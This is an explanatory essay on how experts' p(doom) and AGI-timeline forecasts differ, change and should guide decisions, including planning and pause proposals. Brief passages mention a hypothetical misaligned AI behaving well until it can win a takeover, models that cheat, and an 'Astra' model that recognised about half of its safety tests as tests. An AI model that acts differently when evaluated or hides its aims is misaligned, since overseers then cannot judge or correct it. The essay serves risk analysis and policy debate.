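A high estimate of risk over a short period may also refer to a much smaller disaster. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* covers a survey of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. These estimates are therefore not directly comparable with Shlegeris's 35% chance of a takeover within ten years. A wave of online fraud, for example, could cause more than $100 billion in losses without making human extinction more likely.

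### If everyone accepted the same date

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI debates from the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the two sides' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. For the people and groups discussed here, a simpler test is to suppose that they all accepted the same arrival date and to ask what they would still argue about:

| Who disagrees | Would a shared arrival date settle it? | What would remain |
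|---|---|---|
| Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor with the AI Futures Project | Partly | Whether ordinary controls work on AI that arrives suddenly |
| The 2023 sceptics with the concerned group | Partly | How soon AI gains power over people, and whether it would want to harm them |
| Christiano with Prakash Narayanan | No | Whether competition and physical limits prevent a takeover |
| Yudkowsky and Soares with Alexander | No | Whether anyone can align superintelligence in time |
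| Byrnes with Christiano | Mostly, since both see a high risk | Which kind of AI to watch |
| The MIT survey with the 2022 superforecasters | No | What counts as a catastrophe |

A shared date would also have to be for a specific event. The sceptics and the concerned group already agreed that AI would outperform people at most work by 2100, but this barely narrowed the gap between their risk estimates. Agreeing on when AI would gain power over people would probably have narrowed it more, because most of the sceptics thought that was the event that mattered and didn't expect to live to see it.

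## How should each estimate change with new evidence?

Suppose someone is sure AGI will arrive eventually and sees a 20% chance of catastrophe no matter when it does. News of faster progress raises their probability of AGI by 2030 from 10% to 60%. The possibility of AGI by 2030 now contributes 12 percentage points to their total risk instead of 2, but the total is still 20%. Most forecasters think an early arrival is more dangerous than a late one, so their totals would rise somewhat.

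Estimates of risk given arrival should depend mostly on other evidence, such as the results of alignment research or how governments respond to accidents.

Accidents are hard to interpret because they show that developers failed to control a system but may also warn people in time. *My p(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, a forum post that revisits each part of an estimate after a year, puts more weight on the warning. After a series of loss-of-control incidents, its author became more optimistic that people would stop a rogue superintelligence in time, because the danger now seemed more likely to emerge gradually than all at once. The author still gave people only a 30% chance of stopping it.

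A person's total can also fall a long way while AI is advancing quickly. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple reports that his p(doom) has dropped from 70-something percent in 2022 to under 5%. He also calls the gradual disempowerment of biological humans, which many people would count as doom, "100% inevitable". He has believed this for as long as he can remember, so the belief doesn't explain the drop unless he used to count disempowerment as doom.

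### A year without a catastrophe

Anna, from the earlier example, has a total risk of 20% and puts 5% of it in the first year. If that year passes without a catastrophe, she can rule out 50 of her 1,000 futures. A catastrophe still comes in 150 of the remaining 950, so her new total is:

(0.20 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 16%

Ben's total is 60%, but only about 1.4 percentage points of that fall in the first year, so the same quiet year lowers his total to 59.4%. If nothing happens, people who expect a catastrophe soon have to lower their totals faster than people who expect one later.

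This calculation uses only the fact that Anna survived. She would also know whether powerful AI had arrived, which matters more. Suppose she thinks that powerful AI is certain to arrive eventually, has a 40% chance of arriving in the first year, and carries a 20% risk of catastrophe whenever it arrives. Suppose also that when it arrives in the first year, 50 of the 80 resulting catastrophes happen before the year ends.

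| Powerful AI arrives | Futures | Catastrophe in year one | Catastrophe later | Total risk after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In year one | 400 | 50 | 30 | 30/350 ≈ 9% |
| Later | 600 | 0 | 120 | 120/600 = 20% |
| At any time | 1,000 | 50 | 150 | 150/950 ≈ 16% |

If powerful AI didn't arrive, Anna has learned nothing about how dangerous it is, and her total stays at 20%. If it arrived and people kept control of it for the rest of the year, her total falls to about 9%. The 16% is an average over both cases, for someone who knows only that the world is still there.

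These results depend on the assumptions. If Anna thought that powerful AI carried a 26% risk if it arrived in the first year and a 16% risk if it arrived later, her total would again start at 20%, but a year without powerful AI would lower it to 16%, even with no news about alignment. She might also take the lack of progress as a sign that AGI will never arrive, which would lower her total a little further.

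The fall to 9% assumes that a dangerous AI would probably act quickly. A misaligned AI might instead behave well until it was confident of winning. If only 10 of the 80 catastrophes came in the first year, a year under control would reduce her risk from 20% to just 18%. (Her original first-year risk would then be 1%, not 5%.)

Near-term risk can rise even after a year without a catastrophe. Suppose powerful AI hasn't arrived, but progress has been so fast that Anna now gives it a 60% chance of arriving in the second year. In the table, it has a 12.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within the year it arrives, so her risk for the second year is 7.5%, up from 5% for the first, while her total risk is still 20%.

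### Did Christiano become more pessimistic?

In March 2023, Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* listed Christiano's estimate as 10–20%. The next month he published his breakdown, with 22% for takeover and 46% for humanity irreversibly messing up its future. Wikipedia's *P(doom)* later listed him at 50%, citing a newspaper article from May 2023. The two lists were probably reporting his answers to different questions, so the difference between them doesn't by itself show that his p(doom) roughly tripled in two months.

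Christiano also warned that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, normally without any new evidence. He advised readers to treat his figures as having half a significant digit. By that standard, a move from 22% to 30% would be too small to be meaningful.

Christiano's dates have moved. The Dwarkesh Podcast's 2023 episode *Paul Christiano* gives his timelines for very powerful AI as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, and describes them as "relatively modest". By November 2026 he put the chance of superintelligence arriving within a year at one in three if developers don't slow down.

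It is harder to say how much his view of the risk has changed, because his 22% from 2023 assumed realistic efforts to prevent a takeover, while his "coin flip" from 2026 assumes development at full speed. In a comment under the 2023 post, he put the chance of takeover by human-built AI at about 50% if nobody tried to avoid it, compared with 15% with realistic efforts. Making no effort isn't quite the same as going at full speed, but that 50% is the closest match to his 2026 estimate, and the two are about the same.

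Christiano's estimate under realistic conditions does seem to have risen, since he now calls that risk "exceptionally high". Earlier dates alone could explain this only if he already thought an early arrival was much more dangerous. For example, an average risk of 22% in 2023 could combine a 50% risk if AI arrives by 2030, which had a 15% chance, with a 17% risk if it arrives later. If someone with those beliefs became certain that AI would arrive by 2030, their estimate would rise from 22% to 50% without their learning anything about alignment. Christiano's post didn't divide the risk by arrival date, so we can't tell whether he thought this. His concerns in his 2026 lectures include models that cheat and companies that can't keep their models secure, which suggests that more than his dates changed.

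### Where did Lifland's 35–40% come from?

Lifland put total risk at about 50% in September 2022, but Wikipedia listed his p(doom) as about 35–40% in June 2025. His forecasts for AGI moved much earlier over the same period, yet he seems to have become more optimistic about the risk.

He didn't, at least on this evidence. The 35–40% comes from a February 2023 interview, *Eli Lifland on Navigating the AI Alignment Landscape* (Gooen, 2023), in which he discussed a report by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith had estimated a 5% chance that misaligned, power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and later raised this to more than 10%. Lifland (2022), in *Review of Joseph Carlsmith, 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'*, treated the risk as a six-step process and reached a higher figure. His estimates from this period cover several questions:

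| When he gave it | What it covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 review | Catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 | 30% |
| 2022 review | Any existential catastrophe involving AI by 2070 | 35–40% |
| 2022, in a book review | AI takeover by 2100 | 35% |
| September 2022 | Any existential catastrophe from AI, with no deadline | About 50% |
| February 2023 | Catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 | "Maybe" 35–40% |

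The 50% estimate has no deadline and includes AI misuse, so it should be higher than the others. It also agrees fairly well with the 35–40% estimate for any AI catastrophe by 2070. In his forecast by arrival period, AGI that arrives before 2060 contributes about 33 percentage points to his total, and arrivals in the 2060s would add a few more.

Only one question appears twice in the table, and his answer to it rose from 30% to 35–40%. He said he didn't think much about the specific numbers, so the rise may mean little.

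The 35–40% figure on Wikipedia was also old. Lifland's median date for AGI was about 2050 in July 2022, 2038 by January 2024 and 2031 by April 2025. Readers who saw "co-author of AI 2027" next to "35–40%" in 2025 could easily have assumed that he held both views at the same time.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later in 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median for AGI as 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026. Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. In 2026 the group's updates concentrated on an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, which is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their median dates were:

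| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| By January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attribute the change in April mainly to faster progress in coding. Kokotajlo had thought the length of task that AI could complete was doubling every 5.5 months, but he revised this to every four months. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough to lower the standard he thought an Automated Coder had to meet. He had required a success rate of at least 80% on tasks that take a person three years, and he cut the task length to one year.

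In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. He combined this date with results from other methods to reach his median of November 2027.

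Neither summary revises anyone's p(doom). Wikipedia dates Kokotajlo's figure of 70–80% to April 2025, before most of these changes.

Leaving the total unchanged is reasonable as a first approximation. In the 2022 thread, Kokotajlo put the risk at 90% if AGI arrived in 2025–2029 and 75% if it arrived in the 2030s. If he still believed this, moving a fifth of his probability from one period to the other would change his total by only three points. But the August update also bears on the danger itself, because the group's model now allows for the time it takes to train a new AI after finding a software improvement, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. It would be useful to know whether this made the forecasters less worried.

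Journalists have sometimes treated these arrival dates as dates for the end of the world. When the AI Futures Project published its new model in December 2025, The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". But HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră cu privire la* (2026), which relays The Guardian's story, notes that the new forecast doesn't estimate when AI might destroy humanity. The group complained that several newspapers had also compared the year it once thought most likely with a different kind of output from the new model.

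### Why are estimates of the risk so hard to test?

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. After a year without a catastrophe, someone who had given it a 5% chance scores 0.0025, and someone who had given it 0.1% scores 0.000001. Both scores look excellent, although one forecaster thought a catastrophe was fifty times more likely. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance to an ordinary event that then happens scores 0.16, which is 64 times the larger of those two scores.

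Other scoring rules can't distinguish the two forecasters much better after a quiet year, because both thought a quiet year was very likely. One gave it a 99.9% chance and the other 95%, so a quiet year favours the lower risk estimate by odds of only 1.05 to 1. If both repeated their forecasts annually, it would take about 46 quiet years to favour the lower risk estimate by ten to one.

Reaching 2100 without an existential catastrophe would be only weak evidence for low estimates of risk. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration gave a 0.12% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100, and the concerned group gave 20%, so avoiding one would favour the sceptics by about 1.25 to 1. The same groups found that events before 2030 would probably resolve very little of their disagreement.

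Forecasters with good records on other questions also disagree about AI risk. Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting team that Lifland helped start, asked 11 of its members for the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came first. Their answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%, and the combined forecast was 25%. Five of the 11 hadn't been heavily involved in effective altruism (a movement in which concern about AI is common) before joining, and their combined forecast was 14%. Those five thought transformative AI slightly more likely to arrive by 2100 than the whole group did, so a later expected arrival can't explain their lower risk estimate.

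Lifland gave little weight to Metaculus forecasts about AI, partly because the site rewards people for making quick forecasts on many questions. He guessed that fewer than a fifth of its AI forecasters had done as much work as it takes to read Carlsmith's report. People have little reason to do that work if the scoring system can't distinguish a careful estimate of 5% from a careless one of 0.1%.

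Forecasts that assume no slowdown also can't be properly tested if one occurs. The Project's August dates assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible. If a treaty or a cautious company delays the Automated Coder until 2032, nobody will know whether it could have arrived in November 2027. The same applies to Christiano's 50% for development at full speed. Several of these forecasters are campaigning for a slowdown, which would prevent a proper test of their most alarming forecasts.

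### Bets on dates

Someone who bets that AI will kill everyone can't collect if they win. A sceptic could instead pay the worried person now and be repaid with interest if the world survives. But this works badly unless the worried person thinks a catastrophe is both likely and soon. Someone who sees a 10% chance that the world ends within ten years should be willing to pay only about one percentage point a year in extra interest on a ten-year loan, and a bank might well offer better terms. At 50%, the extra interest is still only about seven points a year.

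Bets on when AI will reach some level of ability are more practical, because both sides expect to be alive when at least some of them resolve. One reader of *AI 2027* offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, but admitted that the offer made little sense to anyone certain of doom or utopia soon after AGI. Betting on an earlier milestone, such as the Automated Coder, avoids part of this problem because money should still be useful when AI reaches it. Bettors can also agree to cancel the bet if governments restrict AI development.

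They still need to agree on who decides the result. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected Anthropic's prediction to prove clearly false by mid-2027, but warned that a public verdict could take longer if companies keep their most powerful models to themselves. It was also unclear how likely Anthropic thought its prediction was, because "We expect" suggests a probability above 50% but some of its other statements sounded weaker.

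Benchmark results are easier to check, although people can disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still have long timelines if they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a start-up working on automation. Mechanize could therefore lose every bet against Lifland on benchmark scores and still have little reason to change its timelines.

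Bets on the pace of research would have been more informative in 2026. In August, even the most aggressive of the Project's model-based forecasts, Kokotajlo's, put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November at less than 4%. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR's report implied a speed-up of that size. Anyone who had bet on such a speed-up at Kokotajlo's odds could have won at least $24 for every dollar staked, if both sides accepted METR's estimate. Winning would have been good evidence that AGI was closer than Kokotajlo's model had suggested, but very little evidence about what AGI would do.

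## Which estimate should guide decisions?

Total risk measures how much the problem matters. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord points out that even a 1% chance of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. The risk by a given date shows how quickly people need to act. To choose between actions, people also need to know how much each one would lower the risk.

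Suppose a government faces a 10% total risk and can afford only one of two programmes. Emergency controls on AI developers would take six months to set up and then halve the risk for two and a half years. A research programme would take 15 years and then halve whatever risk was left. The best choice depends on whether the risk is spread evenly over three years or over a century:

| Percentage points of risk removed | 10% within three years | 10% over a century |
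|---|---|---|
| Emergency controls | 4.2 | 0.1 |
| Research programme | 0 | 4.3 |

A government that knew only the 10% total couldn't choose between the programmes. If it thought the two patterns equally likely, the programmes would be almost tied, at about 2.1 points each.

*aspiring ai safety researchers should argmax over agi* describes a similar exercise for individuals. You write down the probability you give to AGI arriving in 2027, 2032 and 2042, make the best plan for each date, and estimate how much each plan would lower p(doom). You then multiply each reduction by the probability of its date and choose the plan with the highest result.

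This method undervalues plans that work on several dates. Suppose you give AGI a 30% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 35% chance of arriving on each of the other two dates. A plan that lowers the risk by three points only if AGI arrives in 2027 lowers it by 0.9 points on average. A plan that lowers the risk by one point whenever AGI arrives is better, but if you designed it for one of the other dates, this method counts only its benefit on that date and scores it 0.35.

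### Should people plan for an early arrival?

People often use "leverage" to mean how much difference someone's work would make if AI arrived at a particular time. Researchers disagree about whether leverage is higher if AI arrives early or late, and the answer affects which careers people choose and which projects funders support.

Toby Ord argued in a 2026 essay that people should plan for a broad range of dates. He forecasts the arrival of AI that at least doubles the pace of scientific progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. His median is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from about three years away to more than a hundred. He gives such AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect loses only about a fifth of its expected value. According to Wiblin, Ord accepts that work aimed at early arrival has special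 advantages and thinks governments do too little of it. But he wants the safety community to cover every plausible date, with different people specialising in different dates.

In a reply to the essay, Ryan Greenblatt argued that most people should focus on short timelines. He gave AI a 25% chance of fully automating AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He thought work aimed at those years would accomplish more because fewer people would have had time to start working on the problem, the danger would be greater, and researchers could plan around companies and techniques that already exist. He expected most of this work to remain useful if AI took longer, but thought work designed for a late arrival would be less useful if AI came early.

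Ord and Greenblatt disagree less than it may seem. Suppose immediate work is three times as valuable if AI arrives within five years as it is if AI arrives later, and a five-year project is worthless if AI arrives before it is finished. Suppose also that their two milestones are the same. With Ord's 20% chance of AI arriving within five years, the project is the better choice if it is worth more than 1.75 times as much as immediate work in the futures where AI arrives later. With Greenblatt's 50%, it has to be worth more than four times as much. Both would therefore favour a project worth ten times as much, but only Ord would favour one worth twice as much.

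Multiplier, a blog on AI policy, uses the example of a master's degree to show how much the leverage assumption matters. The degree takes all of 2027 and 2028 and makes a student 40% more effective each year from 2029 through 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, seven years of work without the degree are worth as much as five years with it (5 × 1.4 = 7).

Multiplier then replaces the arrival date with a forecast of when people will make the most important decisions about AI, some of which may come after transformative AI exists. Greenblatt endorsed rough figures that put 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The degree now scores 63, against 60 without it, because the student misses only the 15 points before 2029 and gets 40% more from the 45 points in 2029–2036.

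But if work before 2029 has three times the leverage of work in 2029–2036, the student misses 45 points instead of 15, and going straight to work scores 90 points to the degree's 63. Multiplier took the factor of three from a survey on a slightly different question, and says the factor may be totally wrong. In this example, any factor above 1.2 makes the degree the worse choice.

The head of the advocacy group PauseAI US thinks people spend too much time on timelines and should choose actions that work whenever AI arrives. She has seen people abandon projects that would have peaked around 2029 to look for faster but worse ones. That's a good objection to changing plans after every new model, but large changes in a forecast still matter. If someone thinks AGI has a 90% chance of arriving within 20 years, they should expect a 20-year project to have a 10% chance of finishing in time. If they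 lower their forecast to 40%, the project's chance rises to 60%.

### Forethought's case for later futures

Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise be good. Forethought therefore multiplies the reduction in takeover risk by the expected value of the future without a takeover. Its authors, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, estimated that value on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible future:

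| AI automates AI research by | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Each figure is the product of four probabilities: that people avoid extreme concentration of power, that they avoid other global catastrophes, that the people in charge have good enough values, and that society does not go wrong later as people refine those values or try to reconcile them. The 2035 figures are the highest mainly because a small group is more likely to seize power in the 2027 scenario and China would probably have more influence in the 2045 one. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, but 2035 still has the highest figure.

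By these estimates, preventing a takeover is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. Someone who could lower takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should focus on the 2027 scenario only if they could lower the risk there by at least about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that standard. Funders are less likely to, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before 2028 with so little time to train researchers or start organisations. With more time, the effective altruism community might keep growing at its historical 10–25% a year, which would make it two to six times as large after eight years. Funders might also be able to hire huge numbers of AI workers that people can still control. But governments and other donors would have had longer to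 address the problem, so each extra dollar might do less.

The 30–50% bonus depends heavily on what people value. Taylor and MacAskill place almost all value on near-best futures, so a future where people survive in fairly ordinary conditions adds almost nothing. Someone who mainly wants people to survive should give the bonus much less weight, which gives them a stronger reason to focus on early arrival.

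For work that improves the future without affecting takeover risk, such as preventing AI-assisted coups, Forethought tentatively recommends planning for AI to arrive more than ten years from now. This work is wasted if AI takes over anyway, which Forethought thinks is less likely if AI arrives late. Greenblatt found this the most sympathetic counterargument. He doubted that so much effort should go to improving the future, or that such work has more leverage later, but he was very uncertain about both.

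In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney explains that a person's p(doom) can also affect which dates they should plan for. If p(doom) is low, catastrophes may happen mostly in futures where AI arrives unusually early, so those are the futures to work on. If p(doom) is very high, futures where AI arrives early may be almost hopeless, and extra work may be more likely to change the outcome in futures where people have longer to prepare. An increase in p(doom) could therefore be a reason to plan for a later date, even without new evidence about when AI will arrive.

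In the survey of guests at the February 2026 summit, respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into preventing takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards putting in less. The overall average was slightly negative, at −0.14 on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Respondents agreed far more about the danger of people using AI to seize power. On that question, 43 of the 59 wanted more resources, and the average was +0.78.

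Forethought's argument doesn't fully explain this split. Forethought recommends takeover work if AI arrives in two to ten years, and at least half of the later group expected AGI by 2036. They may have thought that takeover work already had enough support compared with other causes. One critic pointed out that the question was also ambiguous, because some people may have imagined dividing a fixed budget and others a growing one. The critic also noted that several widely read memos for the meeting had promoted work on human takeovers.

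Respondents also chose up to three fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy were near the top, while technical safety research came tenth out of 14, chosen by 15% of respondents.

### Should the headline be a 10% date?

A 2026 forum post proposed replacing the median date for AGI with the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving. Its author argued that countries need to agree on a global treaty against superintelligence before the danger becomes likely. Combined forecasts from Metaculus and two betting sites gave AGI about a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, so the author called for an immediate pause. The post compared this forecast to learning that aliens had a 10% chance of landing within the year.

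For emergency planning, this is better than a median. Someone who waits until AGI is more likely than not will often be too late.

But 10% isn't the right threshold for every decision. If a precaution is easy enough to be worth taking at a 2% risk, it is already overdue by the 10% date. A 10% chance of AGI is also not the same as a 10% chance of catastrophe. The author expected superintelligence to follow AGI quickly and to be extremely dangerous, but one reader put both the chance of AGI that year and the chance of doom given AGI at no more than 10%, for a combined risk of at most 1%.

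Another reader objected that the forecasts covered tests such as exam questions and a video game, which an AI could pass without being dangerous. The author replied that a single system able to pass all of them would be general enough to automate AI research. That was the author's guess, and forecasters could answer the questions as written without sharing it.

Forecasters with similar 10% dates can also disagree widely about later years. Early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's 10% date for AI as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks was 2027, and Ord's for transformative AI was about 2029. Their medians were 2030 and 2038, and the upper ends of their 80% intervals differed by decades. These differences would matter much more to people deciding whether to found a university department than to people planning for an emergency, who could treat the two forecasts as nearly the same.

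Even if a forecaster's 10% dates are accurate, most of them will pass without the event. Ord worries that the public starts complaining that a prediction has failed once any named year arrives. This would be a bigger problem with 10% dates than with medians. Giving the 10%, 50% and 90% dates and the chance that the event never happens would help.

### What is a delay worth?

In his Astral Codex Ten post on his p(doom), Scott Alexander estimates a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before AI passes the point of no return. If the United States opened negotiations immediately, he would give them only a 15% chance of success. He thinks an AI disaster, growing public alarm or a new American government could improve the odds.

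His "pause" is closer to a slow, supervised continuation. Each country would monitor the other's data centres, and both would limit training to a pace that let researchers test each generation of AI thoroughly. He thinks this could gain 20 to 50 years. A complete stop seems less realistic to him because it would eventually become too easy for small groups outside the two countries' control to race ahead.

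If a pause removed the danger completely, a 40% chance of one would lower Alexander's 20% p(doom) to 12%. He keeps it at 20% partly because he thinks pauses are more likely in futures that would have gone well anyway, and partly because he expects a pause mainly to postpone the danger. Before rounding, he would put the risk a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below when he allows for the possibility of one. If those figures were 22% and 18%, the risk in futures with a pause would have to be 12%:

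0.6 × 22% + 0.4 × 12% = 18%

So even after rounding to 20%, he could think AI is much less dangerous in futures with a pause, though part of the ten-point difference would come from those futures being safer to begin with.

Delaying an AI catastrophe without making it less likely does not lower P(doom), but people now alive would benefit from the delay. If AI had a 20% chance of killing everyone soon, a pause that postponed this danger by 30 years without reducing it would give an average of six more years of life to someone who, barring an AI catastrophe, had at least 30 years left.

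A pause has its own dangers. Alexander guesses that over 30 years, biological weapons, nuclear weapons and social collapse would each have a 5% chance of destroying humanity. If these risks are independent, the combined risk is about 14%. Spread evenly over the 30 years, it would shorten the same person's life by about two years on average, so the pause would still give them a net gain of about four years. But the total risk of catastrophe would rise from 20% to 31%. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now could therefore support a pause that someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival would oppose.

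The longer a pause lasts, the more it has to reduce the danger from AI to avoid raising the total:

| Length of pause | Other catastrophes during the pause | Total risk if AI stays equally dangerous | AI risk needed afterwards to keep the total at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.5% | 22% | 18% |
| 30 years | 14% | 31% | 7% |

This helps explain why Alexander calls a pause of about five years a "no-brainer" but is less sure about 30 years. For a five-year pause to break even, alignment researchers would need to use the extra time to lower the risk by only two percentage points. The table probably makes pauses look worse than they are, because it assumes that biological and nuclear disasters are impossible without a pause. It also leaves out Alexander's hope that a pause would make dictatorship less likely. But it also omits a consideration against pausing, which is that people would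 die during the pause of diseases that an aligned AI might have cured.

### Calls to slow down

Christiano wants developers to slow down immediately, until they have the security and governance to stop later, when stopping matters most. Mowshowitz summarises this as pausing improvements to the algorithms behind the most advanced models. Timing is crucial because Christiano worries that someone would steal a dangerous model during a delay. A company that slows down early has less for foreign governments to steal than one that waits until it has a superintelligence.

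Several of the AI Futures Project's forecasters also campaign for a slowdown. They expect AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027, so they would especially value extra time in the next year or two.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei also called for slower development, in an essay quoted in Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. He had hoped companies would compete to be safer, but concluded that investing in risk prevention was not enough. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains that companies that want a slowdown may still not start one, because a company that holds back risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. OpenAI did pause its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. But it released Astra even though testers had told the company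 they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, partly because it recognised about half of the tests as tests.

Governments have a similar problem with foreign rivals. Christiano acknowledged that not using advanced AI while others do carries risks, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Alexander supports pause campaigners but fears that a badly designed pause could let spare computing power build up, give the lead to countries that don't take part, or calm public concern without slowing AI much.

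Ord sees some of the same dangers, including many developers sitting just below a legal limit, ready to race when it ends. He prefers a moratorium that lasts until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. Over time, people might come to see the ban as normal, and investors might stop expecting it to end. If stockpiled chips were the problem, governments could also restrict the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment.

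Many people doubt that the United States and China could check each other's compliance. Ord thinks most of them haven't spent even a day on the question. He says that during the Cold War the two superpowers sawed bombers in half and left the pieces on runways where the other side's spy planes could see them. Countries might destroy matching numbers of AI chips in a similar way. Chips are much easier to hide than bombers, though, and nobody knows exactly how many China has smuggled in.

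President Trump, who opposes binding AI rules, could also veto any American law that imposes them. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. An AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs, but overriding a veto would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House. Wiblin thinks Congress could make faster progress with narrower measures, such as requiring companies to secure their models before training more powerful ones. That would also remove one of the main obstacles Christiano sees to slowing down later.

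Supporting a slowdown doesn't require a high p(doom) or a short timeline. Stephen Casper, an AI governance researcher, is fairly unworried about a rogue superintelligence causing extinction and describes himself as "anti-timelines". In Shapira's *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, he still backs a pause, because he fears that a few companies will control extremely powerful AI and leave the public helpless. He would also halt research on aligning superintelligence with its creators' goals, whereas most other supporters of a pause want more time for that research.
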